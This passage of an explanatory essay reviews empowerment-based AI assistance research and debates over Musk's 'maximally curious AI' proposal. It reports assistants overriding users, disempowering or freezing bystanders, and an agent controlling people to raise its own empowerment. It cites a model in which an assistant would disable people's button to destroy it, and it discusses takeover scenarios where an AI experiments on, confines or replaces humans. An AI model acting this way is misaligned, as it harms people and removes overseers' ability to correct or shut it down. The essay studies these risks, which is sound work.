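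Du and colleagues also tried a version with 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. A copilot program could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. For its empowerment bonus, the program estimated empowerment roughly by simulating ten random continuations and measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot, compared with 17 per cent with a copilot trained without the bonus. The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the lander, which made it easier to steer. When the researchers made the bonus too large, though, the copilot overrode the player and kept the lander hovering under control instead of letting it land.

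Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, measured another agent's options more simply, by the number or variety of states it can reach within a set number of steps. A helper can estimate this by watching the other agent, without a simulator or a list of that agent's actions. In one test, the helper learned to stand on a switch that kept a door open so the other agent could reach an apple. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded for giving the other agent more choices did about as well as one given the other agent's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield an agent from its pursuers.

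The helper did harm when it looked too few steps ahead. With the apple at the end of a dead-end corridor, it stood in the entrance and kept the other agent out, because the agent would have few moves inside. When it looked further ahead, it stayed out of the way. Looking further ahead doesn't always help, though. When Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the method of Du and colleagues in the same corridor, the helper left the entrance clear when it looked one step ahead but blocked it when it looked 3 or 12 steps ahead.

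People willingly limit their future options to get something they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a couple who have a child and can then go to fewer places on holiday. People wouldn't want an assistant that discouraged them from having children in order to keep their holiday options open.

### From kitchens to computer code

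Simulating possible futures becomes impractical in complicated settings. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to estimate how much a person's action changes the probability of what happens later. In simplified form, the assistant's reward is:

r = log₂ p(later state, given the person's action) − log₂ p(later state, without knowing the action)

Suppose a cook puts an onion in a pot, and this raises the probability that soup will be ready later from 0.2 to 0.8. If the soup is ready, the assistant earns log₂ (0.8 / 0.2) = 2 bits.

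They tested the method in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players played the cook. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Assistant that inferred the cook's reward | Du and colleagues | Assistant that acted at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
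| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one kitchen, the assistant ignored a nearly full pot, waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty one, and then added another onion to that pot. It followed the cook's lead because it was rewarded for increasing the effect of the cook's actions.

This reward uses the actions the person actually takes, whereas the original definition uses the maximum over everything the person could do. Myers and colleagues call the result effective empowerment. It is easier to estimate, since an assistant can observe only what people do, but it loses much of the original's advantage. The neighbour who always gardens has an effective empowerment of zero, the same as the resident under the timetable. The free resident has about 1.36 bits on an ordinary day, and would have 2 if she had no favourite. An assistant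 rewarded this way could increase its reward by disrupting people's habits. The measures of variety that Franzmeyer and colleagues used have the same weakness.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a person at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, although real people's goals are much more selective. Under this assumption, a new arrangement of dust on the floor counts as much as a new cure.

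*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. When a programmer types something predictable, the typing has little influence on the finished program. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To train it, the researchers cut existing programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how probable the next words were. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the assistant should write the first three, which have a combined probability of 0.73. Adding the fourth would lower it to 0.22.

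In simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. With one small model as the assistant, this training more than doubled the success rate of the best alternative. The researchers then had 18 people try the assistant and an untrained version of the same model whose suggestions had a length limit. Neither the participants nor the researchers present knew which was which. The results favoured the trained assistant:

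- 78 per cent of participants would rather use it in practice.
- They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the other.
- It made about 208 suggestions per person rather than 333, and its suggestions were about half as long.

The method assumes that a programmer would be glad to hand over any predictable action, and doesn't measure how many options the programmer has. The assumption is reasonable for routine code. Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could also take predictable actions for people in other settings, but an agent that followed this rule at home would do the gardening even for someone who loves gardening.

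Users' ratings may not correct such mistakes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of the chatbot Claude gave a thumbs-up unusually often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. An assistant trained on these ratings could learn to make people's decisions for them. The researchers add that the ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer, in which case an assistant that kept handing decisions back would override what people want.

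### Useless switches and real goals

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how an assistant that maximises empowerment can fail a person completely. In its example, the person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the assistant can set things up in one of two ways.

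In the first case, the person has a board of seven switches that are unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices. Over three steps, the person's empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. In the second case, the switches don't work, but the person can achieve one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or do nothing. That makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits. The assistant would choose the useless switches, and adding more of them would widen the gap.

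Mutual information also doesn't measure whether people get the results they intended. Suppose one button brings tea and another brings coffee, and someone swaps the wires. A person who doesn't know about the swap always gets the wrong drink, but the two buttons still bring different drinks, so the person's empowerment stays at 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid both problems by measuring power through goals. For each goal a person might have, the assistant estimates C, the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then:

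power = log₂ Σ C²

The sum runs over all possible goals. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice. If the free resident can be sure of doing any of four activities, her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, her power is log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, the same as if she had one certain option. The useless switches add nothing to her power unless flipping them is one of the goals.

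An assistant using this measure also has a reason not to overwhelm people with choices. Suppose someone is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one. On a short menu they nearly always get what they want, but on a very long one the small chances of a mistake add up. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the best menu for this person has about 19 options, whereas an assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

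The assistant doesn't need to know which goal a person has, but it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people behave. The list has the same role as the economists' list of reasonable preferences. If it leaves out a goal that someone cares about, the assistant could remove that person's ability to pursue it and record no loss.

### When helping one person takes power from another

Most of these experiments involve an assistant and one other person or agent. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. They trained an assistant to help only the user, in a grid of 5 by 5 squares with walls and movable boxes. The bystander had goals of its own to reach. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts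 for each set of abilities:

| What the assistant could do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | The same, when it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander, though no one had trained them to. In one layout, the assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

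The choice of reward mattered most when the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the way of helping the user. The assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to interfere.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved fewer goals. The simulated bystanders couldn't complain or change their strategy, as real people would.

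Language models may be poorly prepared for such conflicts. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that they are usually trained as if all instructions came from a single user, and that this training gives them no explicit way to represent trade-offs between people.

Heitzig and Potham propose a formula for combining the power of many people:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

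The sum runs over everyone affected, and ξ (xi) sets how much weight the formula gives to people with little power. Suppose four people have 1 bit each and ξ is 2. Each contributes 2⁻², or 0.25, so the sum is 1 and the total power is zero. If one person loses their only bit, that person alone contributes 1, and no gain for the other three can bring the total back to zero. An assistant following this formula would never take one person's last choice to give those three more. With a lower ξ it might, so the designers must decide how many people's gains can outweigh one person's loss.

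### An agent that empowers itself

Researchers also reward agents for their own empowerment, usually to help them explore. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes such an agent as seeking states where its own actions largely determine what happens next. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) estimates an agent's empowerment from recorded experience, and reports that the estimate improved exploration in simulated tasks where outside reward was rare.

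For an agent with this motive, other people's freedom can be an obstacle. Suppose it can switch a lamp on or off, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If a free resident reverses its choice one time in ten, its empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits. The agent could restore the full bit by locking her out of the room, but it would gain more by controlling her. A resident who obeyed any of four orders would give it 2 bits, while one who ignored its orders would give it none. A free resident might choose to cooperate, but the agent could depend more on an obedient one.

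Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeker, and say that their own method doesn't carry this risk because it empowers the human. But an assistant rewarded for human power may still seek power as a means to that end. Heitzig and Potham expect that theirs might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more of their goals. In a simplified model where people have one button to pause the assistant and another to destroy it, Heitzig and Potham find that it would usually let people pause it, unless they were likely to do so often or would lose a lot of power without its help. In most cases it would disable the destroy button, because destroying it would end its help for good.

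## The proposal that a maximally curious AI would protect humanity

Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI on 12 July 2023 and explained that evening how he hoped to make its AI safe. He said he would pause work on superintelligence (AI smarter than any person at anything) if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. He therefore wanted to build an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China* reports that he thought such an AI would be on people's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity".

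Two days later he added a comparison. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system are probably less interesting than humanity, even all together. His argument has three steps:

1. The AI wants above all to understand the universe.
2. It finds a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them.
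3. It therefore keeps people in existence.

Musk didn't define "interesting". The second step would fail if the AI were rewarded for being surprised, because static is harder to predict than people are. If it were rewarded for learning, the step would hold for as long as it could still learn something from people. The third step is weak because Musk compared humanity with moons and asteroids, which are already in the solar system, but a superintelligence could also choose from anything it could make.

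### Why Musk prefers curiosity to morality

Musk gave two reasons for not programming morality into an AI. Somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and a small change might invert that morality. AI researchers call this inversion the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil double in the *Super Mario* games. The idea is that when an AI learns exactly what good behaviour is, it also learns what the opposite would be.

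The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He sympathised with the worry about whose morality to use, but saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it start praising Hitler. He argued that if the effect were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, since a maximally curious AI could flip into one that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

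Choosing curiosity as an AI's motive doesn't avoid the question of whose values to use either. People are more curious about some things than others, and their interests differ. One person may read every book on dinosaurs and none on tax law, while another does the reverse. Engineers who wanted an AI to share human curiosity would have to decide which truths matter most, and to whom.

xAI's own summary of the second event, reposted in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, sets out the company's aims without describing a reward or a training method. It does explain truth-seeking, as minimising the error between what you think is true and what is actually true. But an agent can also reduce that error by putting the free resident under a timetable. So an AI trained to be maximally truth-seeking in this sense might remove the very things that a curious one would want to study.

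### From curiosity to freedom

Musk repeated the argument in an October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson for the podcast *The Builders*. According to the Chinese translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he said that a curious AI would want to foster humanity to see how it turned out, and that people spread over several planets would be far more interesting than a universe without people. InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives the same account.

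Isaacson then asked whether AI would end up in charge. Musk doubted that people could give orders to something thousands or millions of times as intelligent as they are. He thought it probably wouldn't care about us, and compared us to chimpanzees in the jungle, whose lives humans don't try to manage.

It is hard to reconcile the first answer, in which people are safe because the AI is interested in them, with the second, in which it leaves them alone because it isn't. The comparison with chimpanzees is not very reassuring. The magazine Dazed had pointed out in response to the 2023 version that people are intensely curious about nature and have still cut down rainforests and wiped out species.

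On 1 December 2026, Tablet magazine's podcast *God Coded* released another interview. In the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), Musk said that freedom of action, thought and speech are worth defending, and that people should find a way to instil them in AI. He recalled that someone at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico years earlier had proposed giving AI the goal of maximising humanity's total freedom of action, so that people would be as free as possible to do what they wanted without harming others. Musk called it a good idea.

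The Puerto Rico goal is different from curiosity. An AI with that goal would protect the options even of someone who had nothing left to teach it, as would an assistant rewarded for people's empowerment.

The goal also brings back the problem of choosing whose morality to program, which Musk had hoped to avoid. He told the podcast that much of the world doesn't share these values. An engineer would have to decide what counts as harm and, as with Heitzig and Potham's formula, how far many people's gains can outweigh one person's loss. If the AI simply added up everyone's choices, a huge population with few choices each could score higher than a small one with many choices each.

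### Fruit flies and control groups

Alexander sums up his case against the curiosity plan with the example of fruit flies, which fascinate many biologists but rarely benefit from that interest.

The example supports Musk on one point, that curiosity can be a reason to keep a population alive. Laboratories have bred fruit flies for more than a century because biologists find them useful to study. But that interest has not protected individual flies. When scientists treat their animals gently, it is often because of a law, an ethics committee or their own sympathy. An AI motivated only by curiosity would have none of these reasons to be gentle.

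Alexander also argues that an AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or might compare the two by letting half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Shin was reminded of Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

Whether suffering is more interesting than happiness depends on taste, and nobody knows what an AI's taste would be. The need for a control group is a better argument against the proposal because it applies whichever the AI prefers. An agent that wants to know what makes people flourish has to see what happens when the cause is missing, just as an ideal knowledge-seeker gains from experiments that distinguish between two explanations.

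But no single experiment would need half of humanity. Suppose the AI wants to know how hunger changes people's answers to a yes-or-no question. With 10,000 hungry people and 10,000 well-fed ones, its estimate of the difference would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Adding another eight billion people would make the estimate more precise, but the AI would learn little more. A moderately curious AI might therefore leave most people out of its experiments, but Musk's AI would be *maximally* curious and could always think of another question.

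### Boredom

Alexander also objects that the AI would lose interest. He notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might likewise study human flourishing for a while and then move on, as Schmidhuber also predicts.

Musk could reply that people, unlike rats, keep inventing things. A humanity spread over several planets would presumably invent more, and the AI might be unable to predict it fully for a very long time. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the AI would run out of things to learn about people. But even if it never ran out, it could still turn to something else that taught it more for the same effort. To hold its interest, people would have to remain the better source of learning indefinitely.

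Musk seems to accept a similar point about simulations. He told Isaacson that if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it will end boring simulations, so the most important thing is not to become dull. If an AI treated people that way, a community that wanted a quiet, unchanging life would be in danger. People would have to keep the AI interested to survive, which would limit their freedom.

### Simulated people

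Alexander doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. The AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate people in any situation it liked. If detailed simulations took too many resources, it could use crude ones, like the citizens of the computer game *SimCity*, who are little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, and eventually take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

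The strength of this objection depends on how much the AI already knows. A simulation works out the consequences of the rules it is given. If the AI has misunderstood what makes people fall in love, its simulated people will fall in love for the wrong reasons, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. The AI would have to check against real people. So simulation couldn't fully replace people while the AI understood them poorly, which is also when it would have the most to learn from them.

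This protects only as many people as the AI needs to check its simulations, and only until the simulations are accurate. Whole-brain scans might make that period much shorter, because a good enough copy would behave like the original even if the AI didn't understand why. The AI could then learn by experimenting on the copies, as a biologist learns from a mouse without having designed it. Alexander doesn't know whether simulated people would be conscious, and he thinks the AI wouldn't care.

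### Lizard-people and better uses for matter

Even if the AI wanted living creatures to study, it might not want humans. Alexander wonders whether sentient lizard-people would be more interesting, and suspects they would start to sound that way after the AI had studied human flourishing for a thousand years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the general version of this argument in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and names xAI's plan as an example of the mistake. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It could use people's atoms to make far more symmetrical objects, and factories could make those objects faster than people do, so it wouldn't need to keep people for their symmetrical bodies or the many symmetrical car wheels they make. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same reasoning applies to an AI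 that loves truth or beauty, and that those slogans sound more promising only because the words are nicer.

They then suppose that the AI has some odd idea of symmetry by which humans score best. The people alive today still wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI could clone the best specimen or breed better ones, and store them using as few resources as it could. Farmers have done this to chickens. Nobody has found a more efficient way to make eggs, so chickens still exist, but factory farms keep many of them in miserable conditions, and breeders have produced birds with breasts so heavy that some can't walk. Any pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not just eggs.

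*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that there will always be "far more 'interesting'" ways to use our matter and energy, and that the most fascinating minds to study would almost never be human. An AI that valued people as historical relics might preserve their brains in amber, or keep a digital record of where their atoms used to be.

The argument about matter shows that people probably aren't the most interesting thing an AI could make, but the AI wouldn't have to choose only one thing. Suppose it has already built ten giant observatories, which have answered the easy questions, and turning the Earth into an eleventh would teach it 3 bits a year. If people teach it 5 bits a year, it would learn more by leaving the Earth alone, even if the ten observatories together teach it thousands. Humanity uses a tiny share of the solar system's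 matter and energy, so it would only have to teach the AI more than a small addition to something the AI already had plenty of.

A curious AI might learn more by confining a small number of people than by leaving humanity as it is. Suppose it would learn 5 bits a year from humanity as it is, and 4.9 from 10,000 people in an underground habitat, because most people resemble others it has studied. If it turned the rest of the planet into an observatory and learned another 2.9 bits a year from that, its total would be 7.8. These numbers are invented, and a large, varied civilisation might teach it much more than 10,000 people could. But the AI would always have a reason to look for the version of humanity that used the fewest resources while staying almost as interesting.

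Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a superintelligence would be curious. They expect it to test hypotheses without feeling fascination, just as chess programs win without feeling any drive to win. This is a good reason not to count on curiosity appearing by itself, but it is a weaker objection to Musk's proposal, because he wants to train for curiosity on purpose.

### Training the wrong curiosity

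The remaining question is whether anyone could train an AI to have the kind of curiosity Musk has in mind. Alexander thinks not, at least with the methods of 2023. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour while the AI is in training. He imagines an AI that uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It passes every test of curiosity, and its trainers still don't know which of these goals it has learned:

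- It may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight on the ones people find interesting. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, because then it could be certain of knowing everything there.
- It may be curious about things that exist but not about things that don't exist yet. It might then stop people from having children, who would only complicate matters.
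- It may be drawn to complexity as information theory defines it. It might then replace people with random noise.

He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have such a "superstimulus", something people would find very boring but that scores higher than anything they care about.

His suspicion has been well supported. The noisy television is a superstimulus for an agent rewarded for prediction error, and the device with the hidden seed is one for an agent rewarded for compression progress. An agent whose reward ignores simple noise would probably avoid the static, but no such reward gives it a special interest in people.

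The story about Guatemala assumes that trainers reward actions that look curious to them. Trainers could instead calculate the reward from a formula, as researchers did for agents that played Atari games, and they would then know exactly what they were rewarding. But they would still have to find a formula that ranked people above everything else a superintelligence could study, and the trained AI might still pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training.

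Alexander also has practical worries. Companies can test whether an AI follows orders by using it for office work, and can correct mistakes as the models improve, but no obvious office job would reveal a maximally curious AI's faults. Some researchers hope to ask a slightly superhuman AI to help make later ones safe, but a curious one might prefer to study something else, such as insects.

Alexander's main practical argument is that if Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it started cutting people up. If he built one whose only goal was curiosity, he couldn't reverse that decision. Musk's remarks to Isaacson suggest an answer: nobody will be able to give orders to a mind a million times more intelligent than theirs, so it had better start with a good motive. They disagree, then, about whether an AI would stay obedient after a great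 increase in intelligence. If it would, Alexander's approach is clearly safer, since it allows for mistakes. If it wouldn't, something has to replace obedience, but it would have to be a motive people were willing to live with permanently, and the objections to curiosity are strongest for an AI that no one can correct.

### A more modest defence

Some people who like the idea of a curious AI claim less for it than Musk does. They argue that an agent trying to learn as fast as possible will tend to create complicated systems that it has trouble predicting, and to avoid destroying the ones that exist. Living things are more complicated and harder to predict than rocks, and intelligent ones even more so. Curiosity would then make human extinction less likely, without ensuring that the AI treated anyone well. It might interfere with people to see how they reacted, or destroy them before it noticed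 that they were interesting.

This seems to me too quick to dismiss, and it deserves a fair comparison.

The alternative may be an AI whose goal has nothing to do with people, such as making as many steel plates as possible. That AI would have no reason to spare anyone whose atoms it could use. A curious AI would have at least one reason to spare people, and that reason would be strongest at first, when it knew least about them and could not yet replace them. It might also keep them because it couldn't foresee which questions it would later want to ask, and people couldn't help answer them if they were extinct.

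Unlike the AI that makes steel plates, a curious AI might have a reason to experiment on people. Curiosity may lower the chance that everyone dies but raise the chance that some people live in conditions worse than death. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely each outcome is, which nobody has been able to estimate, and how bad life as an experimental subject would be.

### Existing, being left alone, being well treated and being free

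"Pro-humanity" could mean at least four things, and an AI could bring about some of them without the others.

| Outcome | Example | When curiosity would be a reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| People exist | Fruit flies in a laboratory | People teach the AI more than anything else it could do with what they use |
| People are left alone | Chimpanzees in an undisturbed forest | Watching teaches it more than interfering |
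| People are well treated | A well-kept pet | Healthy, contented people teach it more than others do |
| People are free | The free resident | People's own choices teach it more than any it could make for them |

Musk's argument comes closest to showing that humanity would survive. A curious AI would have a reason to keep some people alive for a while, provided that its formula for curiosity doesn't score noise higher than people and that it can't yet make good copies of them. The argument doesn't establish how many people it would keep or for how long.

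Curiosity gives an AI much less reason to leave people alone. A naturalist who wants to know how animals behave in the wild tries not to disturb them, and an AI might do the same for some of its questions, but to answer others it would have to interfere. Once it lost interest in people, it would stop interfering, as in Musk's comparison with the chimpanzees, but it would also no longer have any reason to leave them the land and energy they need.

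Curiosity is even less likely to make an AI treat people well. An AI that left people alone and merely watched them would record a famine without relieving it. Musk told *God Coded* that a superintelligence might look at human wars much as we look at fights between groups of chimpanzees. Yet in the same interview he said his favorite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent AIs are friendly guardians who help people to thrive. Those AIs care about people, whereas an AI that was only curious would help them only when it could learn something by helping.

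Musk's 2023 argument doesn't mention freedom. He compared humanity with asteroids, but captive people are also more interesting than asteroids. To conclude that a curious AI would want people to be free, he would need to show that free people are more interesting than captive ones, by enough to outweigh what the AI could learn by controlling them. The Puerto Rico goal doesn't need that premise, because it makes freedom the aim. Alexander had also treated freedom as a separate consideration in 2023, when he described an AI that might one day reason about morality for itself. It would consult an idealised blend of thinkers such as Dostoevsky and Martin Luther King, and where they disagreed, it would choose whatever left people most able to make their own decisions.

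## The Interesting World hypothesis and human autonomy

Musk's 2023 argument covers only human survival. The Interesting World hypothesis is that a curious AI would also want people to be free, because free people would make its world more stimulating. It comes from *AI Futures*, an essay about how people might live alongside future AIs. The Fae Initiative, which lists the essay as its own work from 2024, later built an ethical theory on the same idea in *Possibility Space Ethics*. Both texts are self-published, and neither reports an experiment.

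The hypothesis is about independent AGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning an AI that can do nearly anything a person can. An independent one would also act on its own curiosity, which the essay's author thinks today's systems lack. The argument has five premises:

1. An AI can't become intelligent, or stay intelligent, without being curious.
2. A curious AI wants an environment rich in information.
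3. People are a rich source of information.
4. The more autonomy people have, the richer a source they are.
5. An AI with plenty of energy, materials and space has no reason to restrict people.

If all five are true, the AI will protect people's autonomy out of self-interest. The author doubts that people could control an AI much more powerful than they are for long, and thinks persuading it of a shared interest may be their best chance.

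*AI Futures* illustrates the benefit with a calculation. Suppose the next few decades bring four major events, each with a 5 per cent chance of going badly, and one of them is the arrival of independent AGI. The chance that all four go well is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. If a friendly AGI comes first and cuts each of the other risks to 0.5 per cent, the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.995³, or about 94 per cent. But this result depends heavily on the 5 per cent risk that the AGI turns out badly. If hurrying left less time for testing and raised that risk to 20 per cent, the chance would be about 79 per cent, slightly worse than waiting.

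### What the AI would be widening

The Fae Initiative defines possibility space as the options, actions and futures available to a system. A new means of transport can widen its physical side and a new idea can widen its mental side, and the printing press widened both.

The Initiative suggests two proxies. The simpler one is the number of options a person has over time. The other is how much novel information people's interactions could generate, which it expects to be greatest at the "edge of chaos", where a society is neither rigid nor falling apart. It admits that finding a tractable way to measure an action's effect on possibility space still needs research. It also suggests that capable AIs may have to help with the estimates, in which case an AI might be judging how free its own actions had left people.

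The Initiative also cites empowerment as a way to measure options, but an agent can increase its own empowerment by controlling people. Another theory it cites, Alex Wissner-Gross's idea that intelligence is a force that maximises future freedom of action, has the same problem, because an AI could keep as many futures as possible open for itself by restricting people's options.

### Does a capable mind need to be curious?

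The first premise is true of independent AGI by definition, because the author counts curiosity as a requirement for it. The powerful AIs that companies actually build may or may not be curious.

Nate Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that AI agents will need to investigate things, but needn't enjoy it or value it for its own sake. He compares curiosity with the instinct to survive. A robot that has to fetch coffee will stay out of the way of trucks even if it has no fear of death, because being hit would stop it from fetching the coffee. Similarly, it could investigate surprises because what it learns may help it fetch the coffee.

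In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky explain how an agent could seek information without being curious. It can estimate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do if it finds something out. Suppose that, in the past, one in a hundred odd-looking patches of ground had something worth 500 coins buried under it. Digging up such a patch is worth 5 coins on average, so the agent should dig whenever it costs less than that.

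To the objection that nobody can foresee the benefits of most discoveries, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could study past discoveries that proved useful for unexpected reasons, learn what they had in common, and set aside time for similar inquiries. They also think human curiosity is a poor guide to what is useful. For example, a story about Thor throwing lightning bolts holds most students' attention better than the mathematics of lightning, which is far more practical.

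They add that even an AI that started out curious might replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. This is less convincing if the AI values discovery for its own sake. In their own example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because then there would be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to become one that investigated only when doing so was useful for something else, unless there was something it cared about more.

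Some readers of Soares's post disagreed with him. One accepted that a superintelligence could behave curiously through planning, but asked how it would become a superintelligence. A curiosity drive gives a learning system something to practise when outside reward is rare, so this reader expected powerful AIs to have one unless their designers made an effort to leave it out.

Another reader thought that curiosity, like play, solves a problem that animals have and machines may not. A kitten has to play because it can't start life with a copy of an adult cat's brain, but a robot cat could. A fleet of robots that pooled their experience might not need curious members either. Each robot could stick stubbornly to a different theory of how the world works, and the whole fleet would learn from the ones that failed.

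In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), Rentschler and Roberts tested whether exploration can develop without any reward for it. They trained a language model to play three slot machines and rewarded it only for winning. The model wasn't told the odds, which stayed the same for a number of rounds and then changed. In the table, 0 is the score of a player who chooses at random and 1 is that of a player who knows the odds.

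| Average number of rounds before the odds changed | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.04 |

When the odds stayed the same long enough for information to be useful, the model learned to try different machines before settling on one. With 30 rounds, it beat Thompson sampling, a standard method with built-in exploration, which scored 0.61. When the researchers cut the model's memory to 1/32 of its length, its score fell to about zero. So the model explored when it could retain what it found and use it later.

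However, Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on records of random play, so the first round of exploring was already done. Random play is good enough with three slot machines, but it would hardly help in a game where a random player reaches the reward once in a million attempts. Their result supports Soares on what a trained agent needs, but it doesn't answer the reader who asked how the agent would reach that point.

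Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, give the other side some support. They simulated agents with six kinds of intrinsic reward in many computer-generated environments. Agents that sought a mixture of novelty and information gain explored almost as well as possible in every environment and were also very good at collecting outside rewards. Curiosity therefore helps an agent find its way around an unfamiliar world, though the simulations don't show that it is indispensable.

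Engineers can also train for a narrower kind of curiosity. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes PAPRIKA, a method that trains language models on experience from many different environments so that they gather the information a task requires, and no more. An agent trained this way would ask a patient about her symptoms but have no interest in her garden. This is probably the kind of curiosity most customers would pay for, and it gives the agent no reason to make anyone's life richer.

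Some people who think training needs a curiosity drive also consider it dangerous. An AI with such a drive might hesitate to rescue someone from a burning house because it wanted to see what people do in a fire. They think engineers should consider switching the drive off once the AI is intelligent enough to investigate things for the sake of its other goals. Doing so would also remove the motive the Interesting World hypothesis depends on.

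The first premise is therefore too strong. An intelligent AI has to find things out, but it may do so only as a means to something else, in which case it would value free people only while they were useful to it.

### Rich in information, or just lively

"Rich in information" could mean full of variety or full of things to learn, and the second premise doesn't say which. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show how much the two can differ. They imagine a machine with an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display stays dark. In play mode, the display stays on and shows a digit, set by the agent's choice of button, in a random colour.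 The agent already knows the rule that produces them, but the machine doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring.

The agent in inspection mode misses nothing by leaving the display dark, since it knows which digit each button would produce and could toss a coin to choose the colour. The agent in play mode can't work out the answer it is missing, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring tomorrow. Inspection is therefore the better way to explore, but Viteri and colleagues prove that several common rewards favour play.

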